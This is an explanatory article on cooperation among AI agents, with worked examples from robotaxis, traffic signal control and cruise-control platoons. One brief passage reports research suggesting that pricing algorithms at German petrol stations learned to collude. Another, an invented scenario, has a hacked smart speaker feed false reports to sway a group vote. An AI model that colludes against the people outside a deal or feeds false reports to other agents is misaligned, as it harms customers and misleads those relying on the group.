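# Cooperation among AI agents and people in cities, health care and vehicle fleets

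## What cooperation between agents means and how it fails

AI agents cooperate when two or more automated systems work together and their actions affect one another's results. Signals at neighbouring junctions cooperate when they time their green lights together. Robotaxis can cooperate or fail to when they share a narrow street, as can language-model programs that divide the paperwork for a hospital discharge. Most of these groups also include people, as drivers, patients, clinicians and remote helpers. The subject draws on computer science, economics and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

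### Agents, principals and groups

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions toward a goal and acts without a person approving each step. A robotaxi is an agent, and so is a traffic signal that counts the waiting cars and decides which direction gets the green light. A signal on a fixed timer is not, because it observes nothing. In a language-model agent, a large language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step by calling a tool such as a calendar or a database, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this loop of planning, acting and observing, and they count self-driving cars and rule-based automation as agents too. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025)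 acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers, that it is often unclear whether an AI system counts as an agent.

A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. The city's traffic department is the principal of its signals, and a robotaxi company is the principal of its cars. The passenger also has a claim on the car, which can conflict with the company's when a detour benefits the fleet. A language-model agent that books follow-up appointments acts for the clinic that runs it.

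A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another's results. Two traffic signals a block apart form such a system even if they exchange no messages, because every green light at one sends a queue toward the other. A group of agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the design of a single member. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them, which is sensible on a street. In 2024, many of the cars waiting between trips in a San Francisco car park honked at one another, starting as early as four in the morning, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces*. Each car was working as designed, but Waymo had to change the software to quiet the group.

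### Who decides, and on what information

Under central control, a single program uses information about the whole situation to choose every agent's action, as when one computer in a traffic centre sets all the lights. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Those agents keep some freedom over how they do their parts. In a decentralized group, each agent chooses its own actions based on what it can observe, as drivers do on an ordinary road.

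Central control rules out disagreement, but the number of combinations to choose among grows fast as agents are added. Ten junctions with four possible light settings each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations at every step, and the central computer needs a working link to all ten. Hammond and colleagues give the usual reasons for splitting the job: its parts may have to happen in different places at once, a single controller may face a problem too complex to solve, and a group can survive the loss of a member. An orchestrator reduces the work done centrally but introduces hand-offs. A hand-off is the transfer of a task, with the information it needs, from one agent or person to another, and the receiver has to do without anything the sender leaves out. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies about practice in mid-2026, found the orchestrator pattern in coding tools, where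 a lead agent starts workers on sub-tasks in parallel. Customer-facing systems tended to be simpler, with a router passing the case and its full context to one specialist agent, and often only one agent active at a time.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the standard formal model of a group with a shared goal, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which for a row of junctions could be the position of every vehicle and the colour of every light. No agent sees the state. Each gets an observation, such as the vehicle count from the detectors at its own junction, and picks an action. The agents' actions in that step make up the joint action, which, together with some chance, determines the next state. The team then receives a single shared reward, such as minus the total seconds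 of waiting.

A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action based on what it has observed so far. A solution to the model is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that agents usually do better with a memory because they never see the state directly, and past observations carry information that the latest one lacks. For example, if a distant detector counted thirty cars half a minute ago, a traffic signal that stored the count can anticipate their arrival even if the road at the stop line is empty now. The best joint policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come.

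*Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes a central policy, which picks the joint action from the full state, from a decentralized policy, which picks one agent's action from that agent's own record. Designers often make the full state available during training but not afterwards. If each agent has its own reward, there is no longer a single total to maximize, and what is best for one agent depends on what the others are trying to get. Two small tables show what changes.

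### Two cars at a narrow gap

Parked vehicles have narrowed a street so that only one car can pass at a time. A northbound and a southbound robotaxi from the same company arrive at the same time. The company cares about total delay and damage, so both cars get the same payoff. Each cell of the table lists the northbound car's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Southbound car goes | Southbound car waits |
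|---|---|---|
| **Northbound car goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| **Northbound car waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Leaving aside choices made at random, this table has two equally good equilibria, in which one car goes and the other waits. Waiting together is not an equilibrium, because either car could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by going, and neither is a collision. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all partners use the same one. Here, either "northbound first" or "southbound first" would work. If the cars follow different conventions, they fail to coordinate even though neither convention is faulty. They collide if each car's rule is that its own direction goes first, and both wait if each car's rule is that the other direction goes first.

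Identical software does not help by itself. Suppose both cars run the same program, which has no convention for who goes first and makes each car go with probability p. The expected payoff is 2p(1 − p) − 10p², or 2p − 12p². Its maximum is 1/12, at p = 1/12, whereas any convention would give 1. At that p, both cars wait in 84% of attempts, so identical cars will mostly end up in a standoff even if they are cautious and well designed. Any difference that both cars can detect, even compass heading, will break the tie if both use it in the same way.

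Similar-looking failures happen on real streets. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two appeared to have hit each other and the third, coming the other way, had stopped in front of them. Waymo said that two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. Its staff drove them back to the depot. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymo cars that sat motionless at a junction while traffic built up, until one of them turned right. Waymo operated all the cars in both incidents, so a clash of interests is an unlikely cause. But nobody can tell from a short video what the software was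 computing, and nobody has shown that a missing convention was to blame in either city.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. Hammond and colleagues count agents as sharing a goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, as teammates who win or lose together do. Two runners who want the same gold medal don't share a goal in this sense, because each prefers to be the one who wins it.

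The same survey includes a laboratory test of clashing conventions using GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The researchers trained one copy on American driving practice, in which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian practice, in which they pull over to the left. Placed together in simulated scenes, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without the special training. Because the researchers created the mismatch on purpose, the figure indicates how much damage a mismatch does once it exists, but not how often one would arise on a road.

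### When the goals differ

The second table shows the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. The numbers come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), but the players here are two robotaxi companies whose idle cars can either park out of the way or crowd the street outside a railway station. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first.

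| | Firm B parks away | Firm B crowds the station |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A parks away** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Firm A crowds the station** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Firm A gets half a point more by crowding the station whatever firm B does (1.5 instead of 1 if B parks away, 0 instead of −0.5 if B crowds). The same is true for firm B, so the only equilibrium is for both to crowd the station and get 0, although both would get 1 if they parked away. Hammond and colleagues call this conflict. When agents have different but overlapping goals, they count any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another as conflict, even if the agents aren't hostile.

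Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the firms face the same choice again with probability δ, and each plays tit-for-tat, parking away at first and then copying its rival's last move. Steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) to each firm. A firm that crowds every time gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation does at least as well if δ is one third or more, and the threshold is the same for a firm that crowds once and then goes back to copying its rival.

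Language models have not reliably reached such arrangements. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that the survey describes, simulated agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, and results from a simulated lake may not carry over to real streets.

Most encounters in traffic fall between the cases in the two tables. If the cars at the narrow gap belong to rival companies, each company would rather its own car went first, but considers a collision far worse than waiting. Game theorists call this chicken, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that talking may not settle it, because each side has a reason to announce that it is going and to ignore the other's announcement. Hammond and colleagues are willing to treat two automated cars on one road as sharing a goal,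 because the harm from a crash far outweighs anything a risky overtaking manoeuvre could gain. That seems right for collisions but is less convincing for delay, where one company can save time by making another wait.

The same payoffs can describe two petrol stations, with "parking away" standing for keeping prices high. The box with 1 for each is still the best one for the pair, but competition law exists to prevent that outcome because customers, who are not in the table, pay for it. This is collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that harms others or that their principals or the rules forbid. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues in which profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence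 that the algorithms learned to collude. The evidence is indirect, though, because the research measured margins, and learning software may have raised them without any agreement.

The distinction matters for forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that the same progress may worsen conflict and collusion, where the problem lies in the agents' goals, because more capable agents are better at pursuing those goals.

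### Seven risk factors

The survey also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, mostly regardless of the agents' goals. Information asymmetries exist when one agent knows something that another needs. Network effects let a small change in one agent, or in the connections between agents, alter the whole group's behaviour. Selection pressures arise when training or customers' choices favour agents that behave badly. Destabilising dynamics include the feedback loops that can form when agents keep adapting to one another. Problems of commitment and trust prevent deals that would help everyone, because nobody can credibly promise to keep them. Emergent agency occurs when a combination of harmless parts develops a capability or goal that none of the parts had. The last factor, multi-agent security, covers the new ways to attack that a group of agents creates. Hammond and colleagues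 do not claim that the list is complete or that its entries never overlap.

*What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) uses an invented story to show how two of these factors can make individually competent agents fail as a group. Five smart objects, including a phone and a bed, try to judge whether a bullied fourteen-year-old needs help. The phone is 90% confident that he is fine and the bed is 90% confident that he is not, but privacy rules stop them from sharing their evidence. The vote splits two against two with one abstention, so the group takes no action. In another version, a hacked loudspeaker joins the group and keeps reporting that all is well until the average level of concern drops below the threshold for action. The story is a thought experiment with no data, but it illustrates how a vote among agents depends on the quality of the information they receive.

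### Where cooperative AI came from

Computer scientists were working on such problems long before language models existed. Dafoe and colleagues trace this work to distributed AI, the study of how several programs can solve problems together, and to the simulations of interacting agents that researchers built in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers designed multi-agent systems for auctions, negotiation and disaster response, and later turned to agents that learn. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued that the field should study agents whose goals partly conflict as well as agents with the same goals.

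Machine learning, meanwhile, had its most famous successes in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that machine-learning papers directed around 10–15% of their references to multi-agent work at games of pure conflict, against 2% for economics papers. They proposed "cooperative AI" in 2020 as a name for research that would redress the balance, and sorted the abilities it needs under four themes. All four have counterparts on the road:

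- Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, for example whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car.
- Communication lets a car warn those behind it about debris, or lets two makes of car drive close together in a convoy.
- Commitment means making a promise that others can rely on. A driver may open a space for a car that is crossing several lanes, but only if that car will not stop halfway.
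- Institutions are rules and structures that shape everyone's choices, from the side of the road people drive on to congestion charges.

The two tables show why one theme is not enough. The message "you go first" solves the narrow gap problem but doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where each firm does better by crowding the station whatever it has heard. Only a binding promise or a change in the payoffs helps there. Dafoe and colleagues also concede that a group that cooperates well can use that skill to shut others out or coerce them.

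### Who sets the rules

Institutions need someone with the authority to make and enforce them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum shared governance that binds the agents involved. Their framework is for language-model agents, but it also fits signals and vehicles fairly well.

Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent, can change any of them, and trusts them because it knows where they came from. Examples are a city's own signals and a hospital whose agents are all its own. Under federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, and trust between them depends on the shared framework. Two robotaxi companies that exchange data under a city's terms would be an example. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may meet another that nobody can vouch for, so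 trust can only come from verification. At each step, any one organization can use fewer of the available controls, while the risks of the earlier levels remain.

An organization moves from one level to the next by deciding where to deploy its agents, whatever their technical ability. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had mostly stayed at the first level. They had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Agents that did affect one another often did so by accident, through a shared calendar, document or codebase.

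## How traffic signals coordinate across a city

A city's traffic signals usually belong to one department and share a goal, so when they interfere with one another the failure is miscoordination. It happens because the street between two junctions has room for only so many cars. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that the closest two junctions in Pittsburgh's 2012 trial of adaptive signals were 190 feet (58 metres) apart. If each waiting car takes up seven metres, one lane of that street holds eight. Cars leave a queue at about one every two seconds of green, so the upstream junction can fill the lane in sixteen seconds. If the light at the far end is still red, the ninth car stops inside the upstream junction, where it can block the cross street too. Traffic engineers call this spillback. The long green helps the upstream queue but delays other drivers.

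Signals can be timed together so that cars released at one junction meet a green light at the next. Two systems, SCOOT and SCATS, do this centrally by collecting detector data from across a network and sending adjusted timings back to the junctions. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems have the usual drawbacks of central control. Alternatively, each junction can apply a rule by itself, using information from neighbouring junctions.

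### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control started in 1992 as a method for routing data through radio networks. Two groups of researchers adapted it to road junctions about twenty years later. A movement is one way through a junction, such as from the western approach to the eastern exit, and a phase is a set of movements that have green at the same time. Every few seconds, the controller at each junction goes through four steps:

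1. Measure the queue for each movement, and the queues on the street it leads to.
2. Subtract the downstream queue from the upstream queue. If cars split up at the next junction, weight each downstream queue by the share of cars that will join it.
3. Multiply the difference by the saturation flow, which is the rate at which cars leave the queue on green, and add up the results for all movements in the phase. The total is the phase's pressure.
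4. Give green to the phase with the highest pressure until the next step.

In symbols, the pressure of a phase is

P = Σ c(l, m) · [x(l, m) − Σₚ r(m, p) · x(m, p)]

where x(l, m) is the number of cars on street l waiting to enter street m, c(l, m) is the saturation flow, and r(m, p) is the share of cars on m that continue to p.

Suppose a one-way main street passes through junction A and then junction B, and all cars go straight. Cars from the side streets leave the area after crossing the main street, and main-street cars leave after passing B, so neither group has a downstream queue. Each green light lets through up to five cars per ten-second step. The numbers are illustrative.

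| Phase | Upstream queue | Downstream queue | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, main street | 12 | 9 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| A, side street | 7 | 0 | 5 × 7 = 35 |
| B, main street | 9 | 0 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| B, side street | 3 | 0 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

Junction A gives green to its side street, even though the main-street queue is longer, because cars released onto the main street would only join the back of the queue at B. Junction B clears the main street, and ten cars leave the area. If each junction had served its longest queue, only five would have left.

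With no new arrivals, the second step starts with 12 cars on the main street at A and 4 at B, and 2 on the side street at A and 3 at B. The main street now has the higher pressure at both junctions (40 against 10 at A, 20 against 15 at B), so five cars leave A while B is green. This green wave came about because the queue at B had shrunk, without anyone programming it.

### What the theorem promises

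In 2013 the engineer Pravin Varaiya proved that this rule has a property called maximum stability. A demand is feasible if some mix of phases over time gives every movement more average capacity than its traffic requires. For any feasible demand, max-pressure keeps the long-run average of the total queue below some finite number, without a forecast of the traffic. Robbennolt, Chen and Levin (2022) write in *Microsimulation Study Evaluating the Benefits of Cyclic and Non-Cyclic Max-Pressure Control* that the method maximizes throughput if any signal control can stabilize the demand.

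The proof tracks the sum of the squares of all the queues. Moving one car from a queue of 12 to a queue of 9 lowers that sum by 4 (from 144 + 81 to 121 + 100). Letting one car leave the area from a queue of 7 lowers it by 13. The bigger the difference between the two queues, the bigger the drop, so the phase with the highest pressure is roughly the one that lowers the sum fastest. Once the queues are long enough, the expected drop exceeds what new arrivals add, so the queues cannot keep growing.

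The finite number can be large, and the theorem does not show that max-pressure gives the shortest delays. It also relies on assumptions that do not hold on real streets. Queues take up no space in the model, so a street never fills, and a car that leaves one queue joins the next at once. Every movement has its own queue, though many real lanes serve two movements. The share of cars making each turn stays fixed, whereas real drivers may change route to avoid a delay. The original version also leaves out the time lost whenever the lights change. In a simulation that Al Asif and colleagues ran, each change took five seconds of yellow and all-red, which would be half of a ten-second step.

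Researchers have fixed several of these weaknesses, though the fixes usually have drawbacks. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of controllers for traffic simulation, describes how some versions account for short streets by dividing each queue by the number of cars the street can hold. A queue of eight cars then counts as 100% on a street with room for eight, and as 20% on a street with room for forty. Other versions favour the phase that is already green, so the signals change less often.

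Levin et al. (2020) report that practitioners have also criticized the lack of a regular cycle, and propose a version that serves the phases in a fixed order, but its guarantee covers a smaller range of demands. Al Asif and colleagues find that the versions without a cycle generally move traffic more efficiently, but drivers may face unexpected signal changes, and those on a quiet side street may wait a long time.

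### Junctions that exchange schedules

Max-pressure reacts to current queues. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for Pittsburgh, also plans for approaching cars. The computer at each junction groups these cars into clusters, treats each cluster as a job, and searches for the order of jobs that causes the least total delay. In the pilot, it planned 120 seconds ahead. The computer carries out only the first part of the schedule and can recompute the rest every second.

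Each junction then sends its downstream neighbours a forecast of the traffic it will release. They combine this with data from their own detectors to make their own forecasts, which carry the information further along. The method assumes that neighbours will keep to their schedules, which Smith and colleagues call optimistic. Small inconsistencies can make two neighbours' schedules swing back and forth, a problem the researchers call nervousness. Surtrac has one mechanism to damp these swings and another to change the lights early when there is a risk of spillback.

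### Signals that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy toward those that bring more reward. A traffic signal trained this way typically observes its own queues and current phase, and sometimes the queues at neighbouring junctions. Its reward might be minus the number of cars waiting. PressLight (2019) instead based the reward on pressure. MPLight (2020) extended this approach to large networks by having many junctions share one set of learned parameters. Later systems added neighbours' traffic conditions and short-term predictions to what each agent observes.

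Training many signals at once creates a problem that a single learner doesn't have. Suppose the agent at junction A learns to release cars early in each minute because B is usually green when they arrive. The agent at B then learns that it does better by giving its side street the green light at that time. The same action at A now leads to a queue at B, although neither the roads nor the demand have changed. When A adapts, arrivals at B change too, and what B has learned goes out of date. This problem is called a shifting environment, or non-stationarity. Basic reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps leading to the same spread of outcomes, and other learners break that assumption. Recorded experience becomes misleading, and the agents may keep adjusting to one another without settling.

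Central training eases the problem because an evaluator with access to every junction's observations and actions can attribute the new queue to B's change of behaviour, whereas A alone could observe only a worse result. After training, each junction runs on local information. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses this approach and also varies the turning shares at random during training, so that the agents respond to the queues in front of them instead of memorizing one traffic pattern. The paper reports that this variation prevented overfitting and that agents with only neighbour observations reached network-level coordination. It leaves grid networks, the usual shape of a city centre, to future work.

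The max-pressure stability theorem does not cover a learned policy, even if its reward is based on pressure, because the policy may not always choose the phase with the highest pressure. Al Asif and colleagues describe a compromise in which learning only tunes parts of a max-pressure controller. In one simulation, tuning when to switch phases and how to weigh the queues cut total delay by about 44% compared with an established max-pressure version. The tuned controller has no stability proof either, but a 2026 design that learns how to combine several kinds of pressure does.

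There is little evidence from real roads. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the approach as largely untested for the complex, coordinated timing that cities actually use. The closest large deployment controls speed limits on a motorway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system made about 35 million decisions in six months, and its developers' preliminary data show a 26% lower crash rate. This suggests that agents trained in a simulator can run for months on a real road, but setting speed limits doesn't involve dividing green time between conflicting streams of traffic, as signal control does.

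Researchers have also brought language models into signal control. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) adds one to deal with unforeseen incidents, and *LATS* (2026) uses one to help train learning signals. In HeraldLight, the system in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025), language-model agents set timings to the second. The case for using language models seems stronger for incidents than for ordinary timing, because they can read a report about a burst water main and a queue-based rule cannot. For ordinary timing, max-pressure needs only a few multiplications and comes with a proof that would no longer apply if a language model chose the phase.

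### Results on real streets

The Surtrac pilot covered nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. Smith and colleagues, who built the system, tested it by driving twelve busy routes with a GPS recorder, under the old timings in March 2012 and under Surtrac in June. Each time, they drove the routes three times in each of four periods of the day. Weighted by traffic volume, travel time fell by 26% and waiting time by 41%. The gains were smaller in the evening rush, when travel time fell by 23% and stops by 9%. In three of the four periods, four of the twelve routes got worse on at least one measure. Emissions fell by an estimated 21%, based on a fuel model.

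Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, so lighter traffic can't explain the improvement. But the pilot had no comparison area that kept its old signals, and three runs per period is a small sample. The old timings were also fairly easy to improve on, because they dated from early 2011, redevelopment was changing the district's traffic, and one of the nine junctions had a single fixed plan with no coordination. A U.S. Department of Transportation page reports 40% less waiting and 20% lower emissions, but those figures come from the same pilot, not a second measurement.

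Google's Green Light instead uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at each junction and recommend changes to the existing timings, including how neighbouring junctions are coordinated. City engineers decide whether to adopt the changes, so Green Light is not an agent in the sense used here. By May 2025 it covered 114 junctions in Boston and was live in 18 cities, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) gave the number of cities as about 20 in July 2026.

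The benefits are harder to establish. Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* cites "early numbers" that indicate a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions. These are best-case figures, and a city would need the average. Engadget reports a 10–20% reduction in fuel use and delay in the first pilot, at four junctions in Israel, but those figures also came from Google.

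Field trials of max-pressure itself are few and small. Al Asif and colleagues list a trial at a single junction in Jerusalem, where travel time fell by about 4% compared with earlier fixed timings. Another controller was tested at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, where the largest reductions in delay on an approach ranged from 12% to 30%. However, it ignored downstream queues, and accounting for those queues is what makes max-pressure cooperative.

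Max-pressure tends to do better in simulations. In *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015), it cut the average travel time on one route from 650 to 475 seconds, or 27%, and the average total queue from 200 cars to 75. The baseline was a set of fixed timings, which could not adapt to an extra 270 cars an hour diverted from a motorway. In the Jerusalem trial, the controller had no neighbouring max-pressure junction to cooperate with and had to keep a fixed cycle and minimum green times. It also estimated travel times from Bluetooth and loop detectors, whereas a simulator can supply exact counts.

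Tuning adds to the gap. Al Asif and colleagues simulated six versions on a grid of 64 junctions and found that delay depended heavily on the length of the time step, and that the best length differed for each version. A researcher can try seven step lengths in a simulator far more easily than a city can on its streets. Making more junctions adaptive can also reduce the benefit. In another simulation that they describe, max-pressure cut total travel time by 8.2% when it ran at all 33 junctions of a network, and by 10.4% when it ran at only eight well-chosen ones.

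### How signal networks fail

Spillback can block traffic even when a controller counts downstream queues. In an example from Al Asif and colleagues, the first car in a turning queue needs the left lane of the next street, which is full. The other lanes are nearly empty, so the average queue is short and the phase keeps a high pressure. The light turns green, but the first car has no room to move and blocks the cars behind it. Live data on which lane each car needs would help. When a whole district has more traffic than it can hold, changing the signals inside it is not enough, so some systems hold cars at the edge by shortening the inbound greens.

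A broken detector is dangerous because its missing data can look the same as an empty road. If a detector always reports zero cars, plain max-pressure control may never give that street a green. If Surtrac loses its link to a neighbouring intersection for less than about 20 seconds, it can manage with recent data. After that, it uses the average flow at its own stop line. If the failure lasts, it can fall back on default green times. The ordinary signal controller enforces minimum and maximum greens throughout.

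Coordinated signals have sometimes served pedestrians and cyclists poorly. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reports that Pittsburgh's walkers and cyclists noticed longer waits while cars idled less, because Surtrac's cameras mainly detected vehicles. The junctions coordinated well, but the total delay they worked to reduce left out people walking and cycling. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade to lengthen crossing times. In Seattle's Mercer corridor, The Urbanist, which campaigns for walkers, documented adaptive signals that skipped the walk phase after people had pressed the button.

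Max-pressure can include pedestrians in two ways. One version forces a crossing to open once it has been closed for a set time, and the other counts waiting pedestrians when calculating pressure. In simulations of the first version, shortening the time limit reduces delay for pedestrians but increases it for drivers.

Buses raise a similar question, because a plain queue count treats a full bus as one vehicle. *OCC-MP* (2024) multiplies each movement's weight by the average number of people per vehicle in its upstream queue. If the road ahead is clear, a movement with a queue of one 40-person bus and three single-person cars gets a weight of 43, while one with twelve cars averaging 1.5 people gets 18. In simulation, this shortened bus journeys considerably and delayed private cars only slightly.

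A power cut disables a junction's controller, detectors and radio link together, so the software fallbacks fail too unless the junction has a battery. Drivers then need a rule that works without any equipment. The usual American rule is to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, so drivers go in order of arrival and each junction works independently of the others. Robotaxis also had to follow this rule in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

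## How automated cars affect the traffic around them

On a motorway, the flow of traffic depends on how each driver follows the car ahead, and a jam can form without an accident, roadworks or a slip road. When a driver briefly slows down, the driver behind reacts a moment later and, being closer by then, has to brake slightly harder. If this repeats down a long line of cars, someone eventually stops. Cars keep leaving the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards through the traffic. Traffic engineers call this a stop-and-go wave. An automated car can weaken or strengthen this wave, depending on how it follows the car ahead.

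### Jams on a circular track

In 2008 a Japanese team led by Yuki Sugiyama put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep a steady speed of about 30 km/h. The track had no bottleneck, but a cluster of stopped cars soon formed and moved backwards around the circle.

American researchers later repeated the experiment with one car that could switch to automatic control, and described it in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). One of their controllers, FollowerStopper, holds a set speed unless the gap ahead becomes too short for the rate at which it is closing. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the car keeps its set speed while the gap is above 15 metres, slows down below that, and aims for a complete stop at 7.5 metres. When the car ahead speeds up, the controlled car lets it pull away. When the car ahead brakes, the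 extra room absorbs most of the change, so the drivers behind have less reason to brake.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that this one car reduced the variance of speeds on the ring by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. In another run a person controlled the car, so the benefit comes from how the car is driven and doesn't require a computer.

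A ring exaggerates one car's effect on traffic, because nobody can overtake it and its influence travels around the ring to the cars in front. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, add that all the cars in the ring experiments drove below 30 mph and met about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a real motorway. They also list a saving of only 15% for the FollowerStopper test, calculated with the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model, so the estimate depends heavily on how researchers calculate fuel use from speeds.

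### When a disturbance grows

A line of cars is string-stable if a speed disturbance does not grow from one car to the next. When a car's speed rises and falls regularly, the gain of the car behind is the size of its speed swing divided by that of the car in front. String stability means that this gain is at most 1 at every frequency.

In a line of identical cars, the gains multiply. With a gain of 1.1 per car, a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, over ten cars. Over thirty cars the factor is about 17, so a 3 km/h dip in speed at the front becomes a dip of about 52 km/h, enough to stop slow traffic. With a gain of 0.95, the disturbance shrinks to about 0.6 of its original size after ten cars.

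The condition has to hold at every frequency because real disturbances mix slow and fast swings. If the gain is 0.95 at most frequencies but 1.1 for swings that repeat every twenty seconds, the other swings fade along the line of cars while the twenty-second swing grows until it dominates.

### Cruise control with and without a radio

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts the car's speed to keep a chosen time gap. The time gap is how long the car would take to cover the distance to the car in front. The system reacts late because braking takes time to show up in the measurements. Half a second after the car ahead starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared, it has slowed by only 1 metre per second and the gap has shrunk by only 25 centimetres. The following car then needs more time to build up its own braking.

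In a standard textbook model, the system is string-stable only if the time gap is at least twice the car's lag in carrying out a command. A car with a lag of 0.8 seconds would need a gap of at least 1.6 seconds. If the Nissan Rogue had that lag, two of its three gap settings (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds) would amplify waves.

Experiments suggest that this problem is common. *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) notes that manufacturers often could not apply the theory directly, and that their commercial systems were string-unstable. George Gunter and colleagues, for example, tested seven 2018 car models and found that all seven had unstable systems.

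In cooperative adaptive cruise control, each car also transmits its acceleration by radio. The car behind can start braking almost as soon as the car ahead does, before the radar has much to measure, so it can follow more closely without amplifying the disturbance. A line of vehicles driving close together this way is called a platoon. The messages are a form of V2X, which is radio communication between vehicles and between vehicles and roadside equipment. The receiver needs some way to authenticate them.

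In 2014, Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover published a comparison of ordinary adaptive cruise control and a cooperative controller, using four production cars on the road. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, the front car's speed changes grew as they passed down the line, but with the cooperative controller the cars followed smoothly and the line was stable. This was an easy case because all four cars ran the same software, while a motorway platoon could mix makes with different brakes and delays.

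When the radio link fails, the cars lose their advance warning while they are still close together. A platoon travelling at 30 metres per second with gaps of 0.6 seconds has 18 metres between cars. If the cars need 1.6 seconds to be stable on radar alone, each gap has to grow to 48 metres. To open the gaps within a minute, each car must drive half a metre per second slower than the car ahead of it. The tenth follower then has to drive 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h, slower than the leader, so the safety response slows the traffic behind. Opening the gaps more gradually makes the slowdown gentler but leaves the line unstable for longer. A car can also estimate the acceleration of the car ahead from radar readings, which is less accurate than receiving it by radio but better than ignoring it.

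### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of wave smoothing, the MegaVanderTest, took place near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. CIRCLES, a consortium of Vanderbilt, Rutgers and Temple universities and the University of California, Berkeley, put 100 cars, mostly Nissan Rogues, into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24. People steered and supervised the cars while software controlled the speed. Along 4.2 miles of the motorway, 276 roadside cameras also recorded the surrounding traffic.

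*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the two layers of the control system. A central speed planner combined live traffic data from outside suppliers with data from the test cars, and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in the car then determined how to use the target. The planner could take account of a jam a kilometre ahead that the car's own sensors could not detect.

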